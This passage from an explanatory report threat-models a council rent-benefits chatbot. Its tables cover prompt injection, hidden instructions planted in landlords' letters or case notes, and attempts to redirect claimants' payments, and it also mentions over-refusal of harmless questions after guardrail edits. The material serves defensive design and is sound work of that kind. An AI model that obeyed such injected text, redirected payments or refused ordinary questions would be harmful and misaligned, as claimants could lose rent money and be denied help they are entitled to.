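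Incident response belongs in the analysis because it affects the design. An operator can trace the people harmed by a faulty tool only if it has logged every use of the tool and who was signed in. To switch off payments while keeping the advice service open, the operator also needs engineers to have made the two separable.

### A council benefits assistant

Suppose a council wants an assistant for people who claim help with their rent. At launch, it will answer questions using the council's public pages. A few months later, it will read case notes and landlords' letters to show signed-in claimants the status of their claims. In the last stage, it will let claimants change the bank account that receives their payments. The table uses only published classes of threat.

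| Threat and published class | Answers questions | Shows claim status | Changes payment details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice (OWASP: misinformation) | Someone fails to claim | It may also misreport the person's own claim | No change |
| A user overrides the instructions (OWASP: prompt injection) | An embarrassing answer | An attempt to see other people's claims | An attempt to redirect other people's payments |
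| Hidden instructions (NIST: indirect prompt injection) | Possible only in council pages or text the user pastes | Possible in landlords' letters and case notes too | The same text could start a change of account |
| An impostor (STRIDE: spoofing) | Gains nothing | Sees someone's claim | Receives someone's rent money |
| Needless powers (OWASP: excessive agency) | Few powers to misuse | Serious if the assistant can read every claim | Serious if it can alter any claim |
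| Disputed actions (STRIDE: repudiation) | Minor | Minor | The council can't prove who changed the account |
| Revealing that someone claims (LINDDUN: detecting) | Possible through the chat log | Possible through one status message | No change |
| Loss of service (STRIDE: denial of service) | People use the website or telephone | No change | A late change may miss a payment date |
| Advice | Proceed after testing the answers | Proceed only if the records system limits access | Do not proceed with this design |

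In the first stage, the main threat is wrong advice. The council would test the system on the most common questions, in claimants' own wording, and the head of benefits would accept the remaining risk. Prompt injection matters less at this stage because a successful attacker gets nothing of value.

Six of the eight threats change when the assistant starts to show claims. Under the analysis, approval would depend on whether the records system uses the identity from the sign-in and ignores any name or claim number that the model supplies. If the system can't do this, the council should wait, even if the model behaves well in testing. This condition would not stop an impostor who has signed in as the claimant. The most likely impostor is perhaps a former partner who knows the password, and a visible address could endanger a claimant who has fled. A status message needs only the stage of the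 claim, the date and the next step, so the council can block the assistant's access to the address.

The last stage again changes six of the eight, and the harms become much worse. The full entry for one of them might read as follows:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | An outsider gets the assistant to send a claimant's payments to a different account |
| Attackers | Fraudsters with stolen logins, relatives, or anyone whose letters reach the case file |
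| Harm | The claimant can't pay the rent and may lose the home |
| Evidence of likelihood | Realized against account recovery at Instagram; no successes in 300 attempts by the council's testers |
| Safeguard | The assistant must ask for a security answer before making a change |
| Assumption | The model always asks, and only the claimant knows the answer |
| Remaining risk | High; the head of benefits declines to accept it |

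The 300 failed attempts only put an upper limit of about 1% on the success rate (three divided by 300). If outsiders made 1,000 attempts over a year, the test result would be consistent with about ten households losing a payment. The council would need about 3,000 failures to lower the limit to 0.1%, and even then a cleverer attacker might do better than its testers. The assumption is also poor, because relatives often know the answers to security questions, and even a model that nearly always asks them will sometimes fail to.

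The council should compare the assistant with its existing web form, which is the better place for the identity check, even though an impostor can misuse a form too and some claimants find forms difficult. In a safer design, the assistant explains how to change an account and opens the existing form, which requires fresh proof of identity. The model then cannot change payments, so the entries for prompt injection, hidden instructions and excessive agency return to what they were in the second stage. Impostors remain as serious a threat as they are on the form today. Claimants lose a little convenience on a task most of them do rarely, and the analysis could support this design.

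### What should reopen the analysis

Tete quotes a manifesto by 15 security and privacy specialists that values "continuous refinement over a single delivery". Continuous refinement is hard to schedule, so it helps to name the events that require a review and the parts of the analysis each one affects.

| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version | Tests and likelihoods |
| Edited system prompt or guardrail | Tests, including for harmless questions that it now refuses |
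| New tool or permission | The diagram, harms, safeguards and remaining risk |
| New source of text | Who can write to it, and what the model can do after reading it |
| New channel, such as telephone | Attackers, entry paths and identity checks |
| Wider access, or a new group of users | Attackers, likelihoods and those affected |
| Incident or near miss, here or at a similar operator | The entry that should have predicted it |

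A new tool requires the most work. A new model can make an attack easier even if the diagram doesn't change. For example, Simula found Mythos 5 less effective at blocking injection. Adding a telephone line introduces speech recognition software, and Moia and colleagues gave attacks on such software a severity of 7.4, among the highest scores in their agent scenario.

New editions of the frameworks should prompt a smaller check. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, and few councils could study each release, but they could use its maturity filter to look only at techniques newly used in real attacks. OWASP's category numbers can change between editions. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2026 edition kept all ten categories but reordered eight. Excessive agency was number eight in the edition that Nagaraja and Bahsi used, number six in 2025 and number three in 2026. A threat model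 that refers to "LLM06" without a year could therefore send an engineer to the wrong weakness.

Some changes happen without the operator doing anything. A supplier may update a model, or a department may start putting a new kind of document in a folder that the assistant already searches. The operator can lock the model version where the supplier allows it, require notice of changes in the contract, and run a standard set of tests every week to catch unannounced changes. When the operator makes a change itself, the most dependable trigger for review is in the release process, where software can block the connection of a new tool until the owner of the risk has approved the revised entry.
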